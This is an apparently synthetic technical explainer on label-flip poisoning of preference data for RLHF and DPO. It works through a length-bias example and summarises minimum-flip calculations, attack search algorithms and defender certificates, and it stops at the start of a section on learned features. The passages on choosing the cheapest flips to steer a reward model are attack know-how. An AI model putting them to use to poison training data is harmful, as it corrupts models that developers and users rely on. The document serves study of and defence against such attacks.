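# How many flipped labels change a model trained on preference data, and when robustness guarantees apply

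## Preference labels, label flips and a worked case

Many developers finish training a language model by having it learn from human comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then records which response is better. The prompt, the responses and that record form a *preference pair*. A dataset often contains tens or hundreds of thousands of these pairs, and it influences how the finished model writes and how long its answers are. This approach is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although one common variant uses no reinforcement learning.

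Some preference labels are wrong because annotators misread, tire or disagree with each other, and an annotator with a motive can record the opposite of what they think. A *label flip* reverses the label of an existing pair and leaves the prompt and both responses unchanged. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes this as swapping the chosen and rejected responses. The *flip cost* of a change in the trained model is the number of labels that someone must reverse to produce it. Two people can put the flip cost for the same dataset at 6% and at 50% of its labels and both be right, as a case small enough to work by hand shows.

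### From labels to a trained model

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs an assumption that connects labels to some underlying measure of quality. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a number $r(x,y)$, the reward. The probability that an annotator prefers $y$ to another response $z$ is then

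$$P(y \succ z \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73% and a lead of 2 about 88%. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any preference probability, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*.

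A *reward model* is a network that estimates $r$. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimising

$$-\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response in each pair and $y_l$ the rejected one. The developer then tunes the language model to produce responses with high reward. A penalty, scaled by a constant $\beta$, discourages it from drifting far from a reference model, normally the version that existed before this stage.

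Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, does without the separate reward model. They started from the known solution to the penalised problem. The best policy (the language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses) takes the reference model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Solving that formula for $r$ gives $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone, and this term cancels when the Bradley-Terry model subtracts one reward from the other. What remains is a loss on the language model itself:

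$$-\sum \log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

In both losses, the label only determines which response comes first in a subtraction, so flipping the label changes the sign of the result.

Exact counting needs one more simplification, so the arithmetic below assumes *fixed features*, meaning that training adjusts the weights on a model's features but not the features themselves. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) describes how reward models are usually built. The developer removes the last layer of a trained language model and uses the internal vector it computes for a prompt $x$ and response $y$ as a list of features $\phi(x,y)$. A new final layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products,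 so the reward is $w \cdot \phi(x,y)$. The probability that $y$ is preferred to another response $z$ then depends on $w \cdot (\phi(x,y) - \phi(x,z))$, where the vector in brackets is the pair's *feature difference*. For DPO the counterpart is a log-linear policy, which *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) defines as one where the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of its weighted feature sum. The same feature difference appears in the DPO loss.

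### One thousand pairs and one feature

This example uses a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs and a reward model with a single feature, response length. The two responses differ in length by 1 (in arbitrary units) in 500 of the pairs and by 0.2 in the other 500. In each group, annotators preferred the longer response in 300 pairs (60%) and the shorter one in 200.

The reward is $w$ times length, and the sign of $w$ decides whether training pushes the language model towards long or short answers. One can find the sign without fitting $w$. The log-likelihood of the labels, which is the reward-model loss with its sign changed, has a single peak, and its slope at $w = 0$ shows on which side of zero the peak lies. At $w = 0$ the model gives both responses in every pair a 50% chance. A pair in which the longer response won therefore adds half its length difference to the slope, and a pair in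 which it lost subtracts half. With a 60–40 split, the average contribution per pair is 0.1 times the length difference, and the total is

$$500 \times 1 \times 0.1 + 500 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 = 50 + 10 = 60.$$

The slope is positive, so training on these labels produces a positive weight. Anyone who does fit it will get about 0.47.

Flipping the label of a pair in which the longer response won changes the pair's contribution to the slope from $d/2$ to $-d/2$, where $d$ is the length difference, so the slope falls by $d$. For a large-difference pair, that is a fall of 1. Sixty such flips bring the slope to zero, and the 61st makes it negative, which makes the fitted weight negative too. No set of 60 flips could make the slope negative, because no single flip in this dataset lowers it by more than 1. Reversing the learned preference for length therefore takes 61 flipped labels, or 6.1% of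 the dataset.

Flipping small-difference pairs is far less effective at changing the weight's sign. Each flip lowers the slope by 0.2, and the longer response won in only 300 of these pairs. Flipping all 300, which is 30% of the labels in the dataset, lowers the slope by 60 and brings the weight to exactly zero, but does not make it negative.

Each flip causes the same fall of $d$ at every weight, not only at zero. If the model gives the longer response a probability $p$, the pair contributes $d(1-p)$ under its original label and $-dp$ under the reversed one, a difference of $d$ for any $p$. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove the equivalent for log-linear DPO with any number of features. There, a flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector, which is $\beta$ times the feature difference, up to sign. The general calculation of the fewest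 flips starts from this result. The result also means that the example applies to DPO if the weight is measured relative to the reference model's weight. Sixty-one flips then make the tuned model lean towards shorter answers than the reference model gives.

The 60% in the example is realistic. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often the labels favor the longer response in three datasets. They found 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT (question answering, with human labels), 59.6% in Stack (technical questions, with labels from upvotes) and 63.1% in RLCD (synthetic dialogue). Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, found 58% in the test portion of a dataset from Anthropic. Replacing 60% with 55.7% lowers the number of flips needed in the example to about 35, and replacing it with 63.1% raises the number to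 about 79.

Real reward models are more complicated than one weight on one feature. The curves that Zhao and colleagues fitted rise almost linearly for short responses, flatten for longer ones and in some cases dip slightly for the longest. An experiment by Singhal and colleagues provides a rough check on the label arithmetic. They discarded pairs until length differences in favour of the preferred response matched those against it, then retrained. In the one-feature example, this would bring the slope to zero. The correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to −0.13 on WebGPT and from 0.55 to −0.09 on Stack, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD. The arithmetic is therefore roughly right for WebGPT and Stack but wrong for RLCD, where the reward model presumably picked up length through other features correlated with it.

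### Flips, added pairs and honest mistakes

Some of the best-known results on corrupted preference data concern added pairs, and it is easy to mistake their percentages for the share of labels an attacker must flip. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) had a language model write responses that mention a chosen entity, such as Coca Cola or Pfizer, in a chosen sentiment. They then added pairs containing these responses to two public datasets, in amounts equal to 1% of one and 4.6% of the other. Reward models trained on the resulting data ranked the planted kind of response above the one annotators had originally preferred in 80% to 95% of test comparisons. Without the added pairs, the figure was 14% to 67%, depending on the dataset and the sentiment.

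Someone who adds pairs can choose their feature differences, while someone who flips labels is limited to those already in the dataset. In the example, an added pair with a length difference of 1, in which the shorter response wins, subtracts 0.5 from the slope. That is half the effect of a flip, because there is no original label to remove. Reversing the weight takes 121 such pairs, but 25 are enough if the length difference can be 5. Nika and colleagues explicitly assume that the attacker can find a pair of responses with any desired feature difference, and they measure the size of an attack by the number of pairs added. Kusaka and colleagues assume an annotator who controls only the label, which they regard as arguably the most realistic threat.

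Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, distinguish between noise, which comes from annotation errors and limited expertise, and flips that an adversary selects. The mathematical counterparts are *random flips*, where each label reverses independently with the same probability, and *chosen flips*, where someone picks which labels to reverse, up to a budget.

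Honest mistakes can be correlated, unlike random flips. Zhao and colleagues note that human raters disproportionately favour longer outputs, and a shared habit like that pushes many labels the same way. If careful annotators would have split evenly on length in the example, and hurried ones wrongly picked the longer response in 50 pairs of each group, those 100 errors would account for the whole slope of 60. A calculation that assumed independent errors would badly underestimate the effect.

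### The cost depends on the goal

The minimum number of label flips is defined only for a specific goal. For the same 1,000 pairs, the fewest chosen flips needed for each goal are as follows.

| Goal | Fewest flips | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model fit the original labels any worse | 1 | 0.1% |
| Bring the weight on length to zero | 60 | 6.0% |
| Make the weight negative | 61 | 6.1% |
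| Make the weight negative through small-difference pairs only | impossible | – |
| Give short responses as strong an advantage as long ones had | 120 | 12.0% |

Published work differs in this way. The flips in *RLHFPoison* (2023) aim to change a single tendency by making a model's outputs longer. Those in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* affect one topic. When the goal is this narrow, most of the dataset may not affect how many flips are needed.

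A more demanding goal is to reach a particular policy. In their paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues define the minimum number of flips only relative to a target policy named in advance, and they count an attack as successful if the trained policy ends up within a distance $\varepsilon$ of that target. The number of flips needed therefore depends on the target and on $\varepsilon$. In the one-feature case, a natural target is the mirror image of the original model, with a weight of −0.47 instead of +0.47. Reaching it takes 120 flips among the large-difference pairs. After 61 flips, the sign has changed, but the weight is only about −0.008, and the model gives the shorter response in a large-difference pair a 50.2% chance of winning. A user of the tuned language model would be unlikely to notice any preference for short answers, so 61 flips are not enough to make the model terse.

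General degradation needs no target, but it needs a measure of damage. One measure is how often the model agrees with the original labels. The original model scores the longer response higher in every pair, so it agrees with 60% of them. Agreement is still 60% after 59 flips, because the weight is still positive, but it falls to 40% after 61. If the measure is instead the probability that the model assigns to the original labels, even the first flip lowers it, because the original weight maximized that probability.

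A defender may prefer to make no assumption about the attacker's goal. Yang and colleagues take this approach in their work on robust DPO, bounding how far any set of up to $K$ label flips can move a policy from the one that clean labels would have produced.

### Why 6.1% and 50% are both correct

Suppose now that nobody selects the flips, and each label in the example reverses independently with probability $q$. Some of the flips hit pairs in which the longer response won, and these lower the slope. Others hit the 40% of pairs in which it lost, and these raise it. On average the slope shrinks to

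$$60 \times (1 - 2q).$$

With 10% random flips it is 48, and with 30% it is 24. It reaches zero at 50% and only turns negative beyond that.

The two answers differ because a random flip lowers the slope less than a deliberately chosen one. The average length difference is 0.6, and the longer response won 20 percentage points more often than it lost, so a random flip lowers the slope by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 on average. At that rate, lowering the slope by 60 takes 500 flips, half the dataset. A flip that someone picks from the large-difference pairs lowers the slope by 1, more than eight times as much.

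The 50% threshold provides very little information about this dataset, because the factor $1 - 2q$ multiplies the expected slope at zero weight for any feature, any set of length differences and any majority, however thin. If annotators had preferred the longer response in 51% of pairs instead of 60%, seven chosen flips would reverse the weight, but the threshold for random flips would still be 50%. A developer can therefore correctly report that a model's tendencies survive 30% or 40% random noise, or use a training method that corrects for the shrinkage, without knowing how many chosen flips would reverse those tendencies.

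The threshold holds only on average. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, 40% random flips leave an average slope of 12 with a standard deviation of about 11, so roughly one run in seven would reverse the weight by chance. At 30% the figure is about one in a hundred, and at 6.1% a chance reversal is practically impossible. Larger datasets make chance reversals rarer still, but they barely change the share of chosen flips needed to reverse the weight. With 100,000 pairs in the same proportions, it takes 6,001 chosen flips, still 6% of the labels.

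Many realistic cases lie between the two figures. For example, an annotator might receive pairs at random and always mark the shorter response as better. This person cannot pick the pairs with large length differences, but the flips all push in the same direction, and each lowers the slope by 0.6 on average. About 100 flips, or 10% of the labels, bring the weight to zero, and one person would produce that many by labeling around 167 pairs.

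## Calculating the fewest flips when the features are fixed

With one feature, counting flips means adding up length differences until the slope reaches zero. A real reward model has thousands of features, and each flip usually changes many weights at once. Counting is still possible when the features are fixed, because the labels then affect the fitted weights only through a single sum, which has one entry per feature no matter how many pairs the dataset contains.

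### How the labels enter the loss

The preference data has $N$ pairs, and the reward model has $n$ features. For pair $i$, the feature difference $\delta_i$ is the features of response $y_i$ minus those of $z_i$. The label $\theta_i$ is 1 if the annotator preferred $y_i$ and 0 if they preferred $z_i$. The model's reward margin for the pair is $t_i = w \cdot \delta_i$. The pair contributes $-\log \sigma(t_i)$ to the loss under label 1 and $-\log \sigma(-t_i)$ under label 0.

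These two expressions are nearly the same. The second equals $\log(1+e^{t_i})$ and the first equals $\log(1+e^{t_i}) - t_i$, so the label only decides whether to subtract $t_i$. Adding up over the dataset gives

$$\text{loss}(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1+e^{w \cdot \delta_i}\right) - w \cdot s, \qquad s = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i \delta_i.$$

The first term contains no labels. The labels affect the model only through $s$, the label-weighted sum of feature differences, which has one number for each of the $n$ features. With 100,000 pairs and 4,000 features, $s$ reduces 100,000 labels to 4,000 numbers.

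At the minimum of the loss the gradient (the list of slopes, one per weight) is zero, which means

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(w \cdot \delta_i)\, \delta_i = s.$$

The left side is the average value $s$ would have if annotators chose according to the fitted model. Training is therefore a search for weights whose predicted sum matches the recorded sum. In the length example, with the longer response always written first, the recorded sum is $300 \times 1 + 300 \times 0.2 = 360$. With a weight of zero, the predicted sum is half the total length difference, or 300. The gap of 60 between the two sums is the slope from the earlier calculation.

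Two sets of labels with the same $s$ give the same loss at every $w$, so they produce the same model. This remains true with a penalty on large weights or early stopping, provided that each training step uses the whole dataset. In the length example, flipping all 300 eligible small-difference pairs lowers $s$ from 360 to 300, and so does flipping 60 large-difference pairs. Both produce the same model, but the first requires five times as many flips.

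### A convex programme for one target

Kusaka and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, turned this redundancy into a general calculation. They collect the feature differences into a matrix $\Phi$ with $n$ rows and $N$ columns, one column per pair, so that $s = \Phi\theta$. The vector $\theta_O$ holds the original labels. The vector $\theta_A$ holds any labels, or label probabilities, that would make training produce the attacker's target model. Their Theorem 1 shows that the cheapest way to reach that model is the solution of

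$$\min_{\theta}\ \|\theta - \theta_O\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi\theta = \Phi\theta_A, \qquad 0 \le \theta_i \le 1 \ \text{for every } i.$$

The objective is to minimise the sum of the absolute changes to the labels, which equals the number of flips when every label stays at 0 or 1. The equality constraint requires the new labels to have the same sum $s$ as the target's. The theorem also covers other measures of the change.

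The problem is convex, so any mixture of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and any local minimum of the objective is global. Standard solvers can therefore find the optimum reliably. With binary original labels, the problem is also a linear programme, because each label contributes $\theta_i$ to the objective if it started at 0 and $1 - \theta_i$ if it started at 1. When the original labels are fractions, Kusaka and colleagues get a linear programme by splitting each change into an upward part and a downward part.

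Theorem 1's one assumption about the data is that the feature differences in the dataset span every feature difference that could arise in use. Otherwise, some combination of weights has no effect on the training loss, and the labels do not determine the model. The assumption normally holds when there are more pairs than features, unless some features duplicate others. Kusaka and colleagues checked that it held for all the language-model features in their experiments.

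A defender can first use the programme to correct flip counts reported elsewhere. Solving it for the labels from any published attack shows whether fewer flips would have produced the same reward model. The number of flips an attack uses is therefore only an upper limit on the minimum number needed. If one attack fails with 5% of labels flipped, an evaluator cannot conclude that more than 5% of labels must be flipped.

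The programme only finds the fewest flips needed to reach one exact target. A behaviour such as favouring short answers corresponds to many targets, and producing it takes only as many flips as the target that needs the fewest. This is why reversing the preference for length took 61 flips, while reaching its mirror image took 120.

Their Proposition 4 compares two fixed sets of features, one of which can represent everything the other can. It shows that reaching the same target reward never takes fewer flips with the richer set, because each extra feature adds another equation that the altered labels must satisfy. Adding features doesn't necessarily protect a model against a change in behaviour, though, because someone who cares only about length doesn't have to match particular values for the other features.

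### Fractions of a label

The solution can contain labels such as 0.4 because Kusaka and colleagues assume that the attacker sets the probability of each label and the developer trains on the average loss under those probabilities. In real data, a label from one annotator is 0 or 1, and a label from $m$ annotators per pair is a multiple of $1/m$.

In the length example, suppose the target requires $s$ to fall by 60.5. The programme's solution is 60 large-difference flips and half of another. No set of whole flips lowers $s$ by exactly 60.5, because every available flip lowers it by 1 or by 0.2. With thousands of real-valued features, an exact match is even rarer. The only whole labels that give the target's sum are then typically the ones the attacker started from.

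When the original labels are binary, few of the labels need to be fractional. A linear programme over a bounded region has an optimal solution at a corner of that region, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm, finds such a corner. With $N$ unknowns, at least $N$ independent constraints must hold exactly at a corner. At most $n$ of these come from matching the $n$ entries of $s$, so at least $N - n$ labels must be 0 or 1. For 100,000 pairs and 4,000 features, at most 4% of the labels are fractional.

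Rounding each fraction to the nearest whole label changes the flip count by at most $n/2$ and moves $s$ by at most half a feature difference per rounded label. The effect of rounding depends on the number of flips as well as the size of the dataset. Rounding 4,000 fractions changes a count of 20,000 flips by at most 10%, but if the programme returns only 500 flips, most of the attack may consist of small fractions that rounding would erase. For a fixed share of flipped labels, the flip count grows with $N$ while $n$ stays the same, so rounding matters little once $N$ is much larger than $n$.

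A defender can use the fractional answer without rounding it. Whole flips are a special case of fractional ones, so reaching the target exactly with whole flips takes at least as many flips as the programme's minimum.

### Bounds without a solver

A lower bound on the cost needs only one direction in feature space. Let $\Delta s = \Phi(\theta_A - \theta_O)$ be the change in $s$ that the target requires, and pick any direction $c$. A flip of pair $i$ moves $s$ along $c$ by exactly $|c \cdot \delta_i|$, one way or the other, so

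$$\text{flips} \ \ge\ \frac{|c \cdot \Delta s|}{\max_i |c \cdot \delta_i|}.$$

Every choice of $c$ gives a valid bound, and some choices give much better ones. Theorem 2 of Kusaka and colleagues amounts to one particular choice. Let $\Phi^\dagger$ be the pseudo-inverse of $\Phi$, which plays the part of an inverse for matrices that are not square. Their formula uses the vector

$$p = \Phi^\dagger\Phi(\theta_A - \theta_O),$$

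which is the part of the label change that affects $s$. The rest cancels in the sum. For flip counts, their lower bound is $\|p\|_2^2 / \|p\|_\infty$, the sum of the squared entries of $p$ divided by its largest entry in absolute value.

The vector $p$ also suggests an upper bound. Changing the labels by $p$ produces exactly the right $s$, with a small adjustment to nearly every label, and costs $\|p\|_1$, the sum of its absolute entries. The catch is that it may push some labels below 0 or above 1. Theorem 3 repairs this by mixing $p$ with the original attack:

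$$\left\| \frac{\alpha^*(\theta_A - \theta_O) + \bar\alpha\, p}{\alpha^* + \bar\alpha} \right\|_1.$$

Here $\alpha^*$ is the largest distance by which any entry of $\theta_O + p$ falls outside $[0, 1]$, and $\bar\alpha$ is the smallest distance from any entry of $\theta_A$ to 0 or 1. The minimum cost is at most this value and at most the cost of the original attack, $\|\theta_A - \theta_O\|_1$.

If any entry of $\theta_A$ is 0 or 1, then $\bar\alpha$ is zero, and the mixture is just the original attack whenever any entry of $p$ overshoots. An attack on a dataset with one label per pair always has such entries, so Theorem 3 rarely guarantees any saving for ordinary data. $\|p\|_1$ is more informative. Kusaka and colleagues found it to be a good upper bound in their tests, although they have no proof that it is always an upper bound.

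In the length example, if we start from the attack that flips 300 small-difference pairs, the vector $p$ changes each large-difference label by about 0.115 and each small-difference label by about 0.023. The lower bound is 60, which is the true minimum, and $\|p\|_1$ is about 69. Theorem 3 only guarantees that the minimum is at most 300.

### When cheaper labels exist

Other labels with the same $s$ exist only if there are enough pairs. *Counting the Faces of Randomly-Projected Hypercubes and Orthants, with Applications* (Donoho and Tanner, 2008) shows how many unknowns are enough when the matrix is random. Applied to labels, the result has a sharp threshold at $N = 2n$. A vector of zeros and ones is almost always the only vector in the permitted range with its value of $\Phi\theta$ when $N$ is below $2n$, but there are almost always others when $N$ is above it.

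By Gordan's theorem, a standard duality result, a set of binary labels is the only one that produces its $s$ exactly when some choice of weights ranks every pair as its label does. So if a reward model can fit the attacked labels perfectly, the same $s$ can't be produced with fewer flips. Otherwise, other sets of labels produce the same $s$, though they may not require fewer flips.

Kusaka and colleagues used synthetic data to test when a different set of labels could produce the same model with fewer flips. They drew the features of both responses from a normal distribution and recorded the first response as preferred in every pair. In one set of runs, the target was the model produced by flipping each label with probability 0.1. In the other, they used RLHFPoison, the length attack, to choose 10% of the labels to flip, with the first feature standing in for length. They repeated each setting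 five times and then solved the programme to look for a set with fewer flips.

For both targets, the solutions needed fewer flips than the original from about $N = 5n$. The reduction grew in proportion to $N$ for the random flips but more slowly for RLHFPoison, presumably because that attack already selects labels that push the model the same way. Wherever $\|p\|_1$ was below the original number of flips, every solution used between the Theorem 2 lower bound and $\|p\|_1$ flips, and $\|p\|_1$ was about 3 to 4 times the lower bound.

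A rough calculation for the random flips explains both findings. Flipping 10% of labels gives a change with squared length $0.1N$. Projecting it onto a random $n$-dimensional space keeps a share $n/N$ of that on average, which leaves $0.1n$. With $N$ well above $n$, the entries of $p$ are then roughly normal with standard deviation $\sqrt{0.1n/N}$, and their absolute values add up to about

$$\|p\|_1 \approx 0.25\sqrt{nN}.$$

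This drops below the original $0.1N$ flips at $N \approx 6.4n$. The true minimum is somewhat below $\|p\|_1$, so fewer than $0.1N$ flips should be enough once $N$ reaches about $5n$. The ratio of $\|p\|_1$ to the lower bound is about 0.8 times the largest absolute value among $N$ standard normal draws. This makes the ratio about 3.2 for 10,000 pairs and 3.6 for 100,000.

On the same assumptions, if 10,000 of 100,000 pairs were flipped at random and there were 4,000 features, someone choosing which labels to flip could produce the same model with at most about 5,000 flips, and possibly as few as 1,400. Real features are correlated, so fewer than the nominal $n$ directions matter, and the reduction in flips may start earlier.

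To measure the effect of rounding, Kusaka and colleagues compared the preference probabilities of the model trained on the rounded labels, which required fewer flips, with those of the target model. They divided the average difference by the average change that the original attack had caused. With one annotator per pair, this ratio could be as low as about 0.1 when $N$ was large enough. More annotators per pair reduced the error further but had little effect on the number of flips. They also derived bounds for learned features and tested the method on language models, where the assumptions behind Theorem 1 no longer hold exactly.

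### Whole flips in DPO

In their ICML 2026 paper on attacks, Yang and colleagues start from DPO and allow no partial flips. Their policy is log-linear, and their loss includes a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|w - w_{\text{ref}}\|^2$ that keeps the weights near those of the reference model and guarantees a unique minimum.

As in the length example, flipping a label changes the gradient by the same amount whatever the model's weights are. Each pair has a fixed vector $v_i$, equal to $\beta$ times the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one, and flipping its label adds $v_i$ to the gradient. The same is true of a linear reward model, without the factor $\beta$. In their work on robust DPO, Yang and colleagues build defences on this property by trimming the pairs whose contributions to the loss look most suspicious.

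Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the original loss at the target weights. For training to settle at the target, the flips must cancel that gradient:

$$\sum_{i \in \mathcal{F}} v_i = -g^\dagger,$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of flipped pairs. Without the penalty, this is the equation $\Phi\theta = \Phi\theta_A$ multiplied by $\beta$. The difference is that Yang and colleagues allow each pair to be either in the set or out of it, with no fractions. They also consider approximate success, where the vector left over after the flips, the gradient residual, has length at most $\varepsilon$.

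Requiring whole flips makes the calculation much harder. Deciding whether any set of flips satisfies the condition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time polynomial in the number of pairs. With a single feature, the exact problem is the subset-sum problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total. Yang and colleagues propose two search algorithms, the Binary-Aware Lattice Attack and the Binary Matching Pursuit Attack.

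A defender should not rely on this hardness for protection, because it concerns finding the exact minimum in the worst case. An attacker can accept an approximate answer that uses slightly more flips. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, solving the linear programme and rounding the result can provide such an answer.

Computing the fewest flips exactly is also easier when the goal is to change one prediction rather than a whole policy. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) studies image classifiers rather than preference models. It computes the largest number of flips that cannot change a given prediction, exactly and in polynomial time, for neural networks so wide that training behaves like a kernel method. In kernel regression, for example, each prediction score is a weighted sum of the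 training labels. With two classes, reversing a prediction then requires moving one number past a threshold, much like reversing the sign of the slope in the length example, whereas reaching a target policy requires matching $n$ numbers at once.

### Certificates

A *certificate* is a proof that no set of up to $K$ flips can produce a specified change. Yang and colleagues give several certificates that rule out reducing the gradient residual at the target to $\varepsilon$ or less, and none requires searching over sets of labels.

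The simplest limits the effect of each flip. Yang and colleagues assume that every feature vector has length at most 1, so a feature difference has length at most 2 and a flip moves the gradient by at most $2\beta$. The flips must cover a distance of at least $\|g^\dagger\|_2 - \varepsilon$, and therefore

$$|\mathcal{F}| \ \ge\ \frac{\|g^\dagger\|_2 - \varepsilon}{2\beta}.$$

Someone with access to the features can replace $2\beta$ with $B$, the length of the longest $v_i$ in the dataset. Either way, the bound assumes the worst case, in which all the flips push in exactly the same direction.

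Two further certificates take the directions into account. Let $V$ be the matrix whose columns are the vectors $v_i$. Its spectral norm $\|V\|_2$ is the largest factor by which multiplying by $V$ can lengthen a vector. A choice of $K$ flips is a vector of zeros and ones with length $\sqrt{K}$, so it shifts the gradient by at most $\sqrt{K}\,\|V\|_2$. No attack with $K$ flips succeeds if

$$\|g^\dagger\|_2 - \varepsilon > \sqrt{K}\,\|V\|_2.$$

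The other certificate uses the *coherence* $\mu$, which is the largest absolute cosine between any two of the vectors $v_i$. It is 0 if they are all perpendicular and 1 if any two lie on the same line. The squared length of a sum of $K$ vectors consists of $K$ squared lengths, each at most $B^2$, and $K(K-1)$ cross terms, each at most $\mu B^2$. An attack with $K$ flips is therefore impossible if

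$$(\|g^\dagger\|_2 - \varepsilon)^2 > B^2\big(K + \mu K(K-1)\big).$$

Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$, every feature difference has length 1 (so $B = 0.1$), and the target has $\|g^\dagger\|_2 = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. Then $s$ has to move a distance of $20/\beta = 200$, and each flip moves it by 1.

| Basis of the bound | Flips needed, at least |
|---|---|
| General limit of $2\beta$ per flip | 100 |
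| Actual limit $B = 0.1$ per flip | 200 |
| $B$ and coherence 0.2 | 446 |
| $B$ and coherence 0.263 | 389 |
| $B$ and coherence 0.807 | 223 |
| $B$ and coherence close to 1 | 200 |

With coherence 0.2, no 445-flip attack succeeds. Yang and colleagues measured the values 0.263 and 0.807 on real preference data. They computed features for pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset with DistilBERT, a small language model, and took two subsets of 401 pairs. A random subset had coherence 0.807, while a subset they picked to avoid similar feature differences had 0.263.

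Coherence is fragile because it depends on only the two most similar pairs. Two near-duplicates in a dataset of 100,000 comparisons bring its coherence close to 1, even if all the other comparisons are unrelated, and reduce its certificate to 200 flips. Datasets that reuse a prompt or a response in several pairs probably contain many near-duplicates.

The direction argument gives defenders a lower bound on the number of flips that can be better than the bound from $B$ and is never worse. A successful attack must move the gradient by at least $\|g^\dagger\|_2 - \varepsilon$ in the direction of $-g^\dagger$, and each label can contribute only once. Defenders can therefore calculate how far each flip would move the gradient in that direction and add these distances, starting with the largest, until the total reaches the required distance. The number of terms in the sum is the lower bound, and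 calculating it takes one multiplication by $V$ and a sort.

These certificates can give very different lower bounds for the same data. Suppose the target above applies to 20,000 pairs with 1,000 features, and the feature differences point in random directions unrelated to the target. The coherence would be just under 0.2, so the coherence certificate would give a lower bound of roughly 450 flips. The spectral certificate would give about 1,340, and the sorted sum about 5,000, a quarter of the dataset. The true minimum may be higher, because the flips must also cancel out in every other direction.

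Real feature differences are not random, and a shared component can make the spectral certificate useless. If every feature difference in this dataset had a cosine of 0.3 or −0.3 with some common direction, such as length, the spectral certificate would give a minimum of only about 22 flips, far below the 200 that $B$ gives by itself. The count from the sorted sum would drop in the same way only if reaching the target required movement along that direction, and the drop would then be real because the flips would reinforce each other.

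### What the tolerance and $\beta$ do to a certificate

A certificate with $\varepsilon = 0$ excludes only attacks that hit the target exactly. In the length example with $\beta = 1$, the mirror-image target requires a shift of 120, so the bound gives 120 flips. Removing the model's preference for length takes only 60 flips, so the larger figure does not guarantee that the preference will survive.

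Yang and colleagues show that if the residual is at most $\varepsilon$, the trained weights lie within $\varepsilon/m$ of the target, where $m$ is the smallest curvature of the loss. A small enough residual is therefore sufficient for an attack to succeed. A defender needs an upper bound on the residual that holds for every successful attack. The largest curvature, which is at most $L = \lambda + \|V\|_2^2/4$, gives this bound. If the trained weights are within a distance $\rho$ of the target, the residual is at most $L\rho$. Setting $\varepsilon = L\rho$ therefore gives a certificate against every model within that distance.

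For the length example without a penalty, $L$ is 130. Weights between the mirror image at −0.47 and zero lie within 0.47 of the target, so $\varepsilon \approx 61$. This lowers the bound from 120 flips to 59, just below the 60 that bring the weight to zero. With many features, $L\rho$ can easily exceed $\|g^\dagger\|_2$, and then the certificate does not rule out any number of flips.

Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller $\beta$ in the denominator weakens each flip, so cancelling a fixed $g^\dagger$ may take more flips, but $g^\dagger$ usually shrinks as well. Without the penalty, it equals $\beta\,\Phi(\theta_A - \theta_O)$, where $\theta_A$ holds the target's preference probabilities, so $\beta$ cancels out of the flip count for a target defined by those probabilities. Halving $\beta$ while leaving $\|g^\dagger\|_2$ at its old value would therefore double the apparent robustness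 even if the labels and predictions stayed the same.

### How far the tests reach

The certificates are theorems that hold for any log-linear model that meets their conditions. The experiments by Yang and colleagues are small and test whether the search algorithms can find a solution that the researchers planted. In each trial, the researchers chose a random set of pairs, added up their vectors $v_i$, and used the total as the required shift, so an exact solution with few flips always existed.

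The experiments on the Stanford data used 7 planted flips among 50 pairs and 10 among 401. In one 50-pair case, both algorithms recovered all 7 flips, and retraining on the altered labels moved the policy about 0.224 from the one that clean labels produced, measured by the sum of absolute differences in probability. In the other runs on the Stanford data, policies trained on the recovered labels typically ended up about 0.012 from the target. The flip rates of 14% and 2.5% were chosen for the experiments, so they do not indicate how many flips it would take to make a model terse or change its answers on a topic.

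The ratio of pairs to features also differs from ordinary preference training. DistilBERT supplies 768 features, which is more than the number of pairs in either subset. The synthetic tests used 20 pairs with 64 features and 200 pairs with 200 features. With so few pairs, the vectors are normally linearly independent, so the planted flips are the only solution, even if fractional flips are allowed. Kusaka and colleagues found savings starting at about five pairs per feature, but Yang and colleagues did not test ratios that high.

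## Whether the calculation holds when the features are learned

Both calculations so far treat the feature vector $\phi(x,y)$ as fixed. Most developers start from an existing language model and let training adjust all its weights, including the ones that compute the features. The feature differences then change during training in a way that depends on the labels. The sum $s$ no longer captures the labels' full effect, so a flip count based on it needs a separate justification.

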